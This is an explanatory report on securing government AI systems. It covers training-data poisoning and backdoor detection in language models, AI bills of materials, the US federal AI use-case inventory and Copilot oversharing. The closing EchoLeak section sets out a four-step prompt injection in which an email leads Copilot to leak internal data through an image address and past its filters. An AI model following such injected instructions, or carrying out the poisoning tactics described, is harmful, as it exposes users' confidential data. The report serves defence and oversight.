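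Later evidence undercuts the agencies' recommendation to add more clean training data so that it outnumbers a small set of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Five months after the agencies published this advice, Souly and colleagues found that mixing extra clean data with the poisoned examples made almost no difference. Clean training after the poisoning did weaken one backdoor, but too slowly and unevenly for an operator to rely on it. The agencies' other suggestion is better. They recommend removing statistically unusual items before training, although this would catch pages of gibberish more easily than plausible text with one false fact.

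### What a hash or signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. A digital signature also identifies the signer. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Suppose the benefits agency downloads a rulebook for its document assistant from another department. One line requires claimants to report a new partner within 30 days. The other department signs the file and posts its hash, which begins with 4f9a.

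| What happened | Hash check | Signature check | Rule the assistant reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the file | Passes (4f9a) | Passes | 30 days, correct |
| An attacker changed 30 to 90 during the download | Fails (d217) | Fails | 90 days, if staff ignore the checks |
| An attacker changed both the file and the posted hash | Passes (d217) | Fails | 90 days, if staff check only the hash |
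| An official typed 90 by mistake before signing | Passes | Passes | 90 days |
| A thief used the department's secret key to sign and post an altered file | Passes | Passes | 90 days |

The hash check shows only that the file matches the posted code, and the signature check shows that someone with the department's key approved this exact file. Neither check shows whether the rule is correct. Likewise, if a company trains a model on poisoned text and signs the result, every customer will receive an authentic copy of a model with a backdoor.

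Hashes would stop attackers from using expired web addresses to tamper with a dataset. NSA and its partners want whoever compiles a dataset to record a hash of each item, so that later users can discard anything that has changed. This doesn't work for a fresh crawl of the web, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. The agencies suggest trusting an item from a fresh crawl only if it appears on many different websites, which would make an attack harder. They admit that filtering web data is still "a best-effort endeavor", and advise organisations that can't check a crawl properly not to use it.

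The agencies want anyone who later changes a dataset to sign the change. This would be useful at the benefits agency, where staff add material every day to the documents that the assistant searches. A signed history would show who introduced a false rule and when. Claimants' letters are harder to protect this way. The agency can sign a letter when it arrives, but the signature proves only that nobody has altered the letter since.

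### Telling drift from an attack

A model can also become less accurate because of data drift, a growing difference between the data it learned from and the data it now receives. For example, a model that sorts benefits letters might make more mistakes after a new law changes what people write about. The agencies recommend checking the model's accuracy and regularly comparing current inputs with the training data.

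As a rule of thumb for separating drift from poisoning, they also suggest treating gradual changes as a sign of drift and abrupt ones as a sign of an attack. The rule is useful for prompting an investigation, but it is a poor basis for a conclusion. One of their own examples of drift, a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, would change the readings overnight. A backdoor causes no change until someone uses the trigger, and a patient attacker could add false documents gradually to make the effect look like drift.

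Drift checks are still worth running, because ordinary faults are probably far more common than attacks. To run them, the agency needs a pre-deployment baseline, such as the model's answers to a fixed set of several hundred letters with known correct labels.

### What goes into an AI bill of materials

Governments have adapted the AI bill of materials from the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the parts in a piece of software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's 2023 argument that AI is software, so these lists should include models and the data they depend on. The G7 countries' cyber security agencies outlined a common approach in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) turned it into a detailed list on 12 May 2026.

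The list has 50 fields in seven clusters. One cluster describes the record itself, including who wrote it and when. The others cover the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The dataset fields include each dataset's origin, hash and sensitivity, such as whether it contains personal or national security data. The system fields include a description of data flows, which would show an agency whether an assistant sends claimants' details to an outside service.

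The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a field for how much a system can decide by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may cover this in separate safety rules. The omission is unfortunate because an agency that learns of a compromised model would want to know at once whether the model only drafts text or can also change bank details. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the list of fields is likely to change as AI develops, so this one may be added later.

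CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner organisations, covers software of every kind. It replaces an American list from 2021 and has 17 data fields. New fields include the hash of each component and the signature of the record's author. CISA and its partners add no fields specific to AI and refer readers to the G7 list instead. Their most useful change for AI is that an SBOM's author must now state whether the information missing from a field is unknown or deliberately withheld. Customers can then distinguish a supplier that never kept records from one that won't share them.

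India's list came earlier, in the *Technical Guidelines* (2025) from CERT-In, the country's computer emergency response team. It has 19 fields for AI, including the model's environmental impact and the uses it is unsuitable for. CERT-In emphasizes purchasing more than the G7 does, recommending that government bodies and essential services require an AI bill of materials in every AI purchase, and that customers build their own internal version from the supplier's record. Some of its recommendations use the word "must", but AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) explains that they are not legally binding. The G7 and American lists are also voluntary.

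### A sample record for a document assistant

The record below uses some of the G7 fields to describe an invented assistant at the benefits agency. The agency runs the search application itself and rents the LLM from a cloud host. The agency's security team wrote the record, and bold type marks what the team cannot fill in.

| Cluster | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author and date | Agency security team, 1 December 2026 |
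| System | Name and version | Claims Document Assistant 2.1 |
| System | Components | Search application, document store, hosted LLM, output filter |
| System | Data flow | Caseworker to application; application to document store and model host; answer to caseworker |
| System | Data usage | Host does not train on the agency's data, according to the contract |
| Models | Producer, name and version | As stated by the host |
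| Models | Hash of the weights | **Unknown: the host does not release the weights** |
| Models | Training methods | Summary in the producer's public documentation; **details unknown** |
| Datasets | Pretraining data: names, origins and hashes | **Unknown: the producer does not disclose them** |
| Datasets | Document store: content and sensitivity | Benefit rules and claimants' letters; personal and health data |
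| Infrastructure | Agency's software | Libraries and versions, from an automatic scan |
| Infrastructure | Host's software and hardware | **Unknown** |
| Security | Controls | Encryption, access by role, output filter |
| Security | Known vulnerabilities | Links to the host's and producer's security notices |
| Performance | Security tests | Results of the agency's own prompt injection tests |

The producer could complete some of the bold entries. It knows what pretraining data it used, so its own record would have to mark that data as withheld, whereas the agency can only write "unknown". Some other entries rest only on the supplier's word. For example, the agency has no copy of the weights to hash, so it can't confirm that the host is running the version it claims to run. At best, the agency can ask the same test questions regularly and investigate if the answers change. Since an LLM's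 answers vary anyway, this would reveal only fairly large changes.

Keeping the record current is also difficult. CISA and its partners want a new SBOM for every software version, but they acknowledge that hosted software changes often enough for this to overwhelm supplier and customer. They suggest that customers could instead fetch a current snapshot automatically through a programming interface. Small agencies would probably need such a service, because their staff won't have time to update 50 fields by hand whenever a host changes something.

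### Whether partial records are worth having

An AI bill of materials may omit the most important part, the training data. A model producer may regard its choice of data as a trade secret, and may fear copyright claims if it names its sources. Without that information, a customer can't look for poisoned datasets. As a substitute, NSA and its partners suggest that customers strongly consider requiring formal certification that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. The certification is considerably weaker because it covers only known compromises, so a producer that never checked for poisoning could truthfully provide it.

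Supporters reply that even an incomplete record saves time in an emergency. CISA and its partners write that organisations with SBOMs can respond significantly faster to news of a vulnerable component, although they give no measurements. CERT-In makes the same argument for AI systems. The reasoning is sound for components that can be identified by name. Suppose researchers discover malicious code in one version of a software library or a model gateway. An agency with 40 AI applications and searchable records could find the affected ones in minutes, then use its inventory of AI uses to decide which to switch off first. Without the records, it would have to ask 40 teams, some of which wouldn't know whether their application was affected.

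An AI bill of materials is less useful for tracing problems in training data than in other components. If researchers find that a widely used web dataset was poisoned, the agency's record will list the pretraining data only as unknown, so the agency can't tell whether its system is affected. A partial record can confirm that a system contains a compromised part, but it can't rule this out. CISA and its partners want software bills of materials (SBOMs) to be complete enough for customers to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the component isn't listed. Blank dataset fields in an AI bill of materials prevent agencies from drawing the same conclusion about poisoned data.

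CERT-In recommends that when someone discovers a flaw, the supplier state whether its product is affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A model producer could check its private records and answer without naming its datasets. The customer would have to trust the answer, but a false statement would get the producer into more trouble than silence would. Agencies could write a deadline for these answers into their contracts. This seems more achievable than full disclosure, and it would provide much of the benefit in an emergency.

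The records are worth having, mainly for the software and models around the hidden training data, but they are useful only if somebody acts on them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices.

### Scanning open-weight models for backdoors

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the producer has published, can examine it directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for backdoors in such models. Models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, so the scanner makes the model generate text without a prompt and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then ranks these strings as possible backdoor triggers by how they affect the model's output and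 its attention, which is how much it draws on each part of its input.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of testing a scanner that detects backdoors in AI models. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

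This is a good result for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but the sample is small. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13 clean models. It also missed backdoors in five of the 41 models, so a clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

The scanner is probably much weaker against triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The researchers' own scoring method ranked this text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An analyst might have noticed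 it but would still have had to work out the trigger. A real attacker could choose a similarly vague trigger, such as letters about a particular kind of disability claim.

Other researchers look inside the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In models with deliberately planted backdoors, the probes detected that the model was about to misbehave with a reported AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe scored a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random normal case more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked without any information about the backdoor's trigger, so an operator could use one to stop a bad answer without knowing what caused it.

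*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar accuracy with sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into many distinct features. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger, some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Blocking certain features suppressed the switch, but the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, but an operator wouldn't. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) examines the weights of a fine-tuned model instead.

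According to AI News, Microsoft's scanning method detects backdoors but does not remove them, and the main remedy is to discard the model. Researchers have had some success in removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, using training that deliberately disturbs the model's internal activity. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them. A public agency should normally discard the model anyway, since it can choose another one and would find it hard to prove that a repair had worked.

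These methods would not help with the benefits agency's hosted model. AI News notes that the scanner needs the model's weights, which the host does not share. The agency could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would let it hash and scan the weights and decide when to change versions. It would also have to secure those computers and find staff who can interpret the scans. If it stays with the hosted model, it can ask the producer to scan each new version and share the results. NSA and its partners already encourage customers to review suppliers' security claims before accepting a model, and want producers to support claims about data filtering with evidence such as test results.

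## The US government's public inventory of its AI uses

An agency needs an up-to-date inventory of its AI uses to know which producers to ask for scan results. US law requires nearly every federal agency to keep one and publish most of it. The government's combined list for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Auditors, researchers and reporters have compared parts of it with what agencies actually run, and their work provides unusually good evidence of where such a list fails.

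### The law and the budget office's rules

President Trump created the inventory by executive order in December 2020, and Congress required it by law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The inventory's aims are transparency, coordination between agencies, and responsible and lawful use, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Security is not among these aims, which may be why so few of the inventory's fields concern it.

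Agencies' early inventories were incomplete and contained errors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 agencies that had reported about 1,200 uses in total, and found that only five had given complete information for every use. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memo, which officials usually call M-25-21, tells agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps most of the reporting duties that the Biden administration had built up. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, who maintains the inventory and updates it at least once a year. The agency must also apply minimum safeguards to its "high-impact" uses and stop any that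 don't meet them.

### What goes on the list

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its work. Each entry therefore describes a task rather than a product, so one chatbot can appear in many entries. Agencies must list planned uses, pilots and uses in full operation, and keep each retired use on the list for one more year. A use counts even if a contractor built the AI or the AI is part of other software.

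The inventory's total of 3,611 is much larger than the number of AI applications in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside reconstruction of OMB's file, lists 1,040 deployed uses, 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 pilots and 314 retired uses. The remaining 340 or so have no clear stage.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, as well as most basic and applied research. They do include research if its purpose is to build a tool for the agency, or if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals.

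OMB also has a shorter procedure for 20 common uses of commercial software, such as summarising reports, writing code and sorting email. An agency only has to confirm that it uses software in these ways, unless a particular use is high-impact. One of the 20 is searching for agency information with a knowledge retrieval system. If the benefits agency bought its document assistant off the shelf, the assistant could fall into this category, and the public inventory would then have a single line for it, with no mention of claimants' letters.

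### A real entry and its fields

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that the Department of Homeland Security uses to identify people. The table arranges FedScoop's descriptions of the app and its entry under OMB's fields. (FedScoop is a news site about government technology.)

| Field | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|
| Agency | Department of Homeland Security |
| Component | Customs and Border Protection; Immigration and Customs Enforcement |
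| Stage | Deployed |
| Start date | May 2025 |
| High-impact | Yes |
| Problem to solve | Confirming a person's identity during law enforcement operations |
| Output | Matches between a person's face or fingerprints and agency records |
| Personal data | Facial images, fingerprints and the agency's records on individuals |

The department listed the app in January 2026, eight months after agents began using it and after the news site 404 Media had revealed its existence.

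Agencies must also link to any public privacy assessment and state whether the use has an authorization to operate, an official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks and let it run. Other fields record the supplier, the data used to train or test the model, and any demographic variables it uses. For deployed high-impact uses, nine more fields cover likely impacts, testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation.

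A security team could use these fields to find the applications that handle personal data, but not to judge how exposed the data is. No field records where the model runs, which databases it can reach or what actions it can take. An authorization to operate may cover a large system that officials approved before anyone added AI to it. An agency would still need an AI bill of materials to identify the components of each system.

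Many agencies also leave fields blank. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that most 2025 entries have no details of how the system was developed. Where agencies do name products, readers can search for them. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot, and an agency that had to remove one supplier's models could start by searching for that supplier's products.

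### Why the published totals disagree

Government Executive reported that, by OMB's count, 56 agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings counts 41 agencies and growth of 69%.

The two growth rates end at almost the same total but start from different ones. Brookings' percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. OMB published its 2024 figures more than once. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* listed the entries as of 16 December 2024, and OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) summarised them again as of 23 January 2025. The 105% figure probably starts from the December list, and the 69% figure from the fuller January one. If so, 69% is the better estimate.

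The agency counts probably differ because OMB has two reporting procedures. Forty-one agencies described individual uses, and the other 15 may have confirmed only that they use common commercial software.

Neither growth rate is a good measure of how much more AI the government uses. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase in Brookings' figures. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much, and that it had started to report research projects it previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Officials told GAO that NASA and the Energy Department had reported fewer uses a year earlier because OMB's guidance clarified the definition of research. A project can therefore leave the inventory one year and return the next without any change in how it works.

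### High-impact uses and the "principal basis" test

Vought calls AI high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on people's rights, safety or access to services, on critical infrastructure, or on strategic assets, including information the government marks as sensitive or classified. He presumes 15 categories of use are high-impact if they meet this test, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure, police risk assessments, benefit fraud detection and federal hiring. An official who disagrees in a particular case must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

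Agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact in 2025, about 12% of the inventory. They apply the label differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its 447.

The Biden administration's 2024 rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Suppose a model at the benefits agency flags a claim as possible fraud, and a caseworker then reads the file and stops the payment. The model significantly influenced the outcome, because the caseworker might never have opened the file without the flag. Under the 2025 test, the agency could argue that it based the decision on the caseworker's own reading.

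Vought's wording does not require that conclusion. He wrote "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and he added that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Still, agencies decided that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not, often citing the principal basis test. The government's personnel office endorsed a similar reading in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. It thought some agencies were being overly cautious and wanted to reassure them.

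Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool can strongly influence a hiring decision without being subject to the safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is easier to apply, although it would cover many trivial uses. The personnel office's reading also relies on officials reviewing the AI's work independently, but agencies are required to monitor whether they do so only for high-impact uses.

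The high-impact label also protects sensitive data less than it might seem to. Vought's definition of AI risk excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data used to train a model or entered into it, and leaves them to the government's general rules on information systems. A chatbot that is not used to make decisions but could leak thousands of case files might therefore fall outside the high-impact safeguards.

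### How many uses lost the label, and how many lacked safeguards

Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries in the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, they labeled 175 high-impact in 2025 and left 32 without that label. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Agencies cited the principal basis test for more than half of the 32. Eight other uses received the high-impact label for the first time.

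The new test thus removed fewer existing uses than its critics might have expected. But Brookings could not match entries whose names had changed, and most 2025 entries had no counterpart in 2024. When an agency applies the narrower test to a new use, there is no earlier classification, so a comparison cannot show a downgrade.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards. For each safeguard, roughly 71% of the 445 high-impact uses have no answer, according to AI Analytics. That figure includes uses not yet deployed, for which agencies are not required to answer. Only 16 uses had an established way for people to appeal. The public cannot tell from a blank field whether an agency skipped a test or did not report it.

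### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives some of the results.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment |
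| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, which removes personal details from text |
| NASA | Reported safeguards in place for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Removed the label from a records system; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
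| Energy | Removed the label from both its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated inventory |

The Veterans Affairs update may mean that the 85% figure is now too high, because that department has almost half of all high-impact uses. At other departments, removing the high-impact label was an easy way to comply. The Energy Department may have been right that an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision, but it did not answer FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security downgraded several uses in a later update, FedScoop reported, and its border agency gave no reason for downgrading an app that checks travellers' identities.

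An agency can also waive a safeguard if its chief AI officer finds that applying it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary of it and renew the waiver every year. Hardly any agency has used this option. The Energy Department waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had not classed the tool as high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common, but an agency that can remove a tool's high-impact label has little reason to seek a waiver it must justify every year.

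The Justice Department had the most serious gap. It has 114 high-impact uses, second only to Veterans Affairs. Before the deadline, Hansen of the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, or finished its work on fail-safes and monitoring. Those uses include tracking vehicles and matching faces and other biometric data across large datasets. Other parts of the department were in a similar position. Under Vought's rules, the department then had to finish the work or stop the uses, but when FedScoop checked in April, the department had posted nothing showing it had done either.

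### Whether publication helps attackers

FedScoop could spot the removed labels because agencies had published both the old and new versions of their lists. But attackers can read the lists too. One Veterans Affairs entry is titled "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". An attacker can learn from it which company's software looks for unusual behaviour on the department's network, and could practise evading a copy.

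OMB's rules would have allowed a vaguer title, because agencies may withhold details that freedom of information law exempts from disclosure if they publish the rest of the entry. They may not withhold anything merely to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics found 24 entries for which agencies had declined to give details, 15 of them from NASA. Its count excludes uses that agencies removed entirely from their public lists.

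For most entries, the benefit of publication seems to outweigh the risk. Public contract documents often name the supplier anyway, and an attacker can hide instructions in a letter to the benefits agency without knowing which model will read it. Security software is different because its value depends partly on attackers not knowing what it can detect. Agencies could publish the purpose, data and safeguards of those tools but keep the product names and network connections in an internal list.

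British departments disclose more about each tool. The GOV.UK Chat record lists the model, its cloud host and how long the team keeps logs, none of which has its own field in the American inventory. But Britain mainly requires records for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, which leaves out much internal office software. Canada publishes impact assessments for automated decision systems and released its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. Australian agencies publish general statements about how they use AI, which do little to show whether a particular system reads a particular set of records.

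### What auditors found missing

For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO gained access to the internal AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The rules allowed it to leave 65 of these, more than half, out of the public inventory because they were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

The internal list also had gaps. IRS officials said the agency had hired contractors to provide several AI tools for building criminal cases, but the list omitted them. Work on software that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022, but the software did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. The software presumably needs detailed records of what employees do, so a security team would want to know about it from the start. Officials blamed some of the delays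 on changing definitions and the time it took to explain the rules to staff.

The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven early-stage uses. Six months later, the agency's inspector general found that it had left out a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers argued that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, since loans and fraud detection are both among the categories Vought presumes to be high-impact. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

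In both agencies, someone knew about the tools missing from the inventory and had usually signed a contract for them. Comparing the inventory with purchasing records would probably have revealed several of them. GAO has separately recommended that Homeland Security verify that its submissions are accurate.

Even an accurate list soon goes out of date. OMB collected the 2025 entries in December, so an agency that relied on the annual list to respond to a flaw discovered the following October would be using information ten months old. Vought requires agencies to update their public lists only once a year, though he encourages continuous updates and some agencies make changes in between.

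### Finding tools that nobody declared

Staff reports miss shadow AI, the use of AI tools without approval, which appears to be common. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators. Staff used unapproved AI at 26 of them, and the other had blocked AI tools early. Some interviewees estimated that as many as 80% or 90% of staff used unapproved tools.

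Most of this use was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports or looking up regulations, but employees had also uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots. One operator found a privacy breach involving code that contained personal information. Nobody reported serious harm or unapproved AI agents. The sample is small, and managers can't report agents they don't know about, so the lack of reported agents is only weak evidence that none were in use. Federal employees have access to the same free chatbots and probably use them in similar ways.

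Network logs are the most direct way to find such tools. They record which internet addresses each device contacts, and software can compare those addresses with a list of known AI services to show who uses each service and how much they upload. DLP software can also check what the uploads contain. One Australian operator had more than 1,300 DLP alerts in a month, and another learned from its logs that staff were uploading a huge volume of documents to ChatGPT. Neither method detects an employee who photographs a screen with a personal phone. Logs may also miss AI features that a supplier switches on inside approved software, because the traffic goes to an address the organisation already trusts. Several operators had found suppliers switching on such features without a risk assessment.

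Access grants reveal tools that connect to an organisation's accounts. When an employee lets an AI note-taker read a work calendar, for example, the organisation's login system normally records the permission. Administrators can list every outside application with access, see what each can read and revoke access for any they don't recognise. This is especially useful for tools that keep reading email long after the employee has forgotten about them. It does not detect text that people paste into a chatbot.

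Billing records are a third source. Finance staff can search card statements and expense claims for AI subscriptions, and cloud invoices for the cost of running models. Some of the Australian operators had employees with their own subscriptions, which a search of expenses would find if the employer had paid for them. Free accounts would not appear. Cloud invoices might also reveal systems that staff had built on their own. At one operator, staff built document search systems with AI, and managers heard about them only when the builders wanted to share them.

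OMB's reporting instructions do not require agencies to run any of these searches. An agency that ran them could compare the results with its inventory every month and ask the owner of each unlisted tool to register it or stop using it. The results would be sensitive because they would show what individual employees do online.

Many of the Australian operators preferred monitoring to a complete ban, and several interviewees warned that a ban would push employees onto personal devices, where nobody could see what they shared. Operators usually supplied an approved assistant instead, most often Microsoft Copilot. This reduced unapproved use but did not end it, particularly where employees found the approved tool less capable.

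## Microsoft 365 Copilot and confidential documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of the assistant that many of the Australian operators supplied, works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It uses an organisation's own mail and files to answer questions, so it can be more useful than a public chatbot but can also expose much more. Microsoft's main safeguard limits Copilot to what each employee is already allowed to read. That limit did not prevent an attack that researchers disclosed in June 2025 or a fault that customers reported in January 2026.

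### What Copilot may read

When an employee asks a question, Copilot retrieves relevant passages from the employee's mailbox, Teams chats and stored files, and from the organisation's shared SharePoint sites. The search uses the employee's permissions, and Microsoft says it reaches only content the employee is authorised to access.

Organisations can set further limits with sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" that staff or software attach to a file or email. If a label also encrypts the content, Copilot returns it only if the employee has both the VIEW right, to read the content, and the EXTRACT right, to copy from it. A label without encryption does not block Copilot by itself, so an administrator has to add a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes anything with that label.

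Suppose a caseworker asks Copilot whether the benefits agency plans to close her office. The table shows how Copilot should treat several documents about the closure.

| Document | Caseworker's access | What Copilot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Closure plan in a managers' folder | None | Leave it out |
| Copy of the plan on a site open to all staff | Can open it | Use it in the answer |
| Her own email about the plan, labelled Confidential and covered by a DLP rule | Can open it | Withhold the contents |
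| Encrypted board paper | VIEW but not EXTRACT | Withhold the contents |
| Encrypted memo whose author chose its readers, not open | VIEW and EXTRACT | Usually leave it out, unless she names the file in her request |
| The same memo, open in Word | VIEW and EXTRACT | Use it in the answer |

Microsoft says Copilot can read labels from the employee's own organisation but not from others. If another department labels a document confidential and sends it to the benefits agency, the agency's DLP rule may not recognise the label.

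### Files shared too widely

The copy of the closure plan on the open site is an example of oversharing, which Microsoft considers one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) attributes oversharing to sites shared with the whole company, public links and group permissions that nobody has reviewed for years. The caseworker could always have opened the plan, but she would have had to know it existed or search through thousands of files. Copilot can find it in seconds when she asks an innocent question.

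Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told John that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. He gave no figures, and Zenity profits from the concern. But Microsoft, which has the opposite interest, similarly warns customers in *Governance in the age of AI* that they can no longer rely on obscurity to protect their files.

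*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, and it measured concern about leaks, not how often they happen.

The obvious remedy is to correct the permissions and label the sensitive files. Microsoft's *Securing AI Adoption in the DIB-Part 2*, written for American defence contractors in late 2026, acknowledges that labelling decades of old documents can take years. It advises customers to start with the collections that AI will reach first, and to set default labels on shared sites so that new files inherit protection. This advice is sensible, but it works best for files that are stored where they should be. The stray copy of a closure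 plan is dangerous because nobody expects to find it on the open site. An agency also needs to search widely accessible sites for sensitive content and remove the excess access, which would protect the plan from curious employees as well as from Copilot.

### EchoLeak

Correct permissions would not have prevented EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data through an employee who was fully entitled to read it. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack, which in outline had four steps:

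1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary work matter, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information from its input and put it in the web address of an image in its answer.
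4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

Copilot's permission checks worked correctly, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the documents. The boundary between text from outside the organisation and data inside it failed. In this form of prompt injection, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation", untrusted text directs a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. David C's rule is to lower a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under that rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal documents as soon as it read the email.

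Microsoft had three other defences against the attack. A filter was supposed to recognise injected instructions, but Ravia explains that an email containing them can look like ordinary instructions from one person to another. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but missed some ways of writing them. Finally, the browser would load images only from a list of approved addresses. No wording could change this rule, but the list included a Microsoft service that would fetch data from other sites. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, explains that this service in effect completed the theft on Copilot's behalf.

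Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have blocked the attack.

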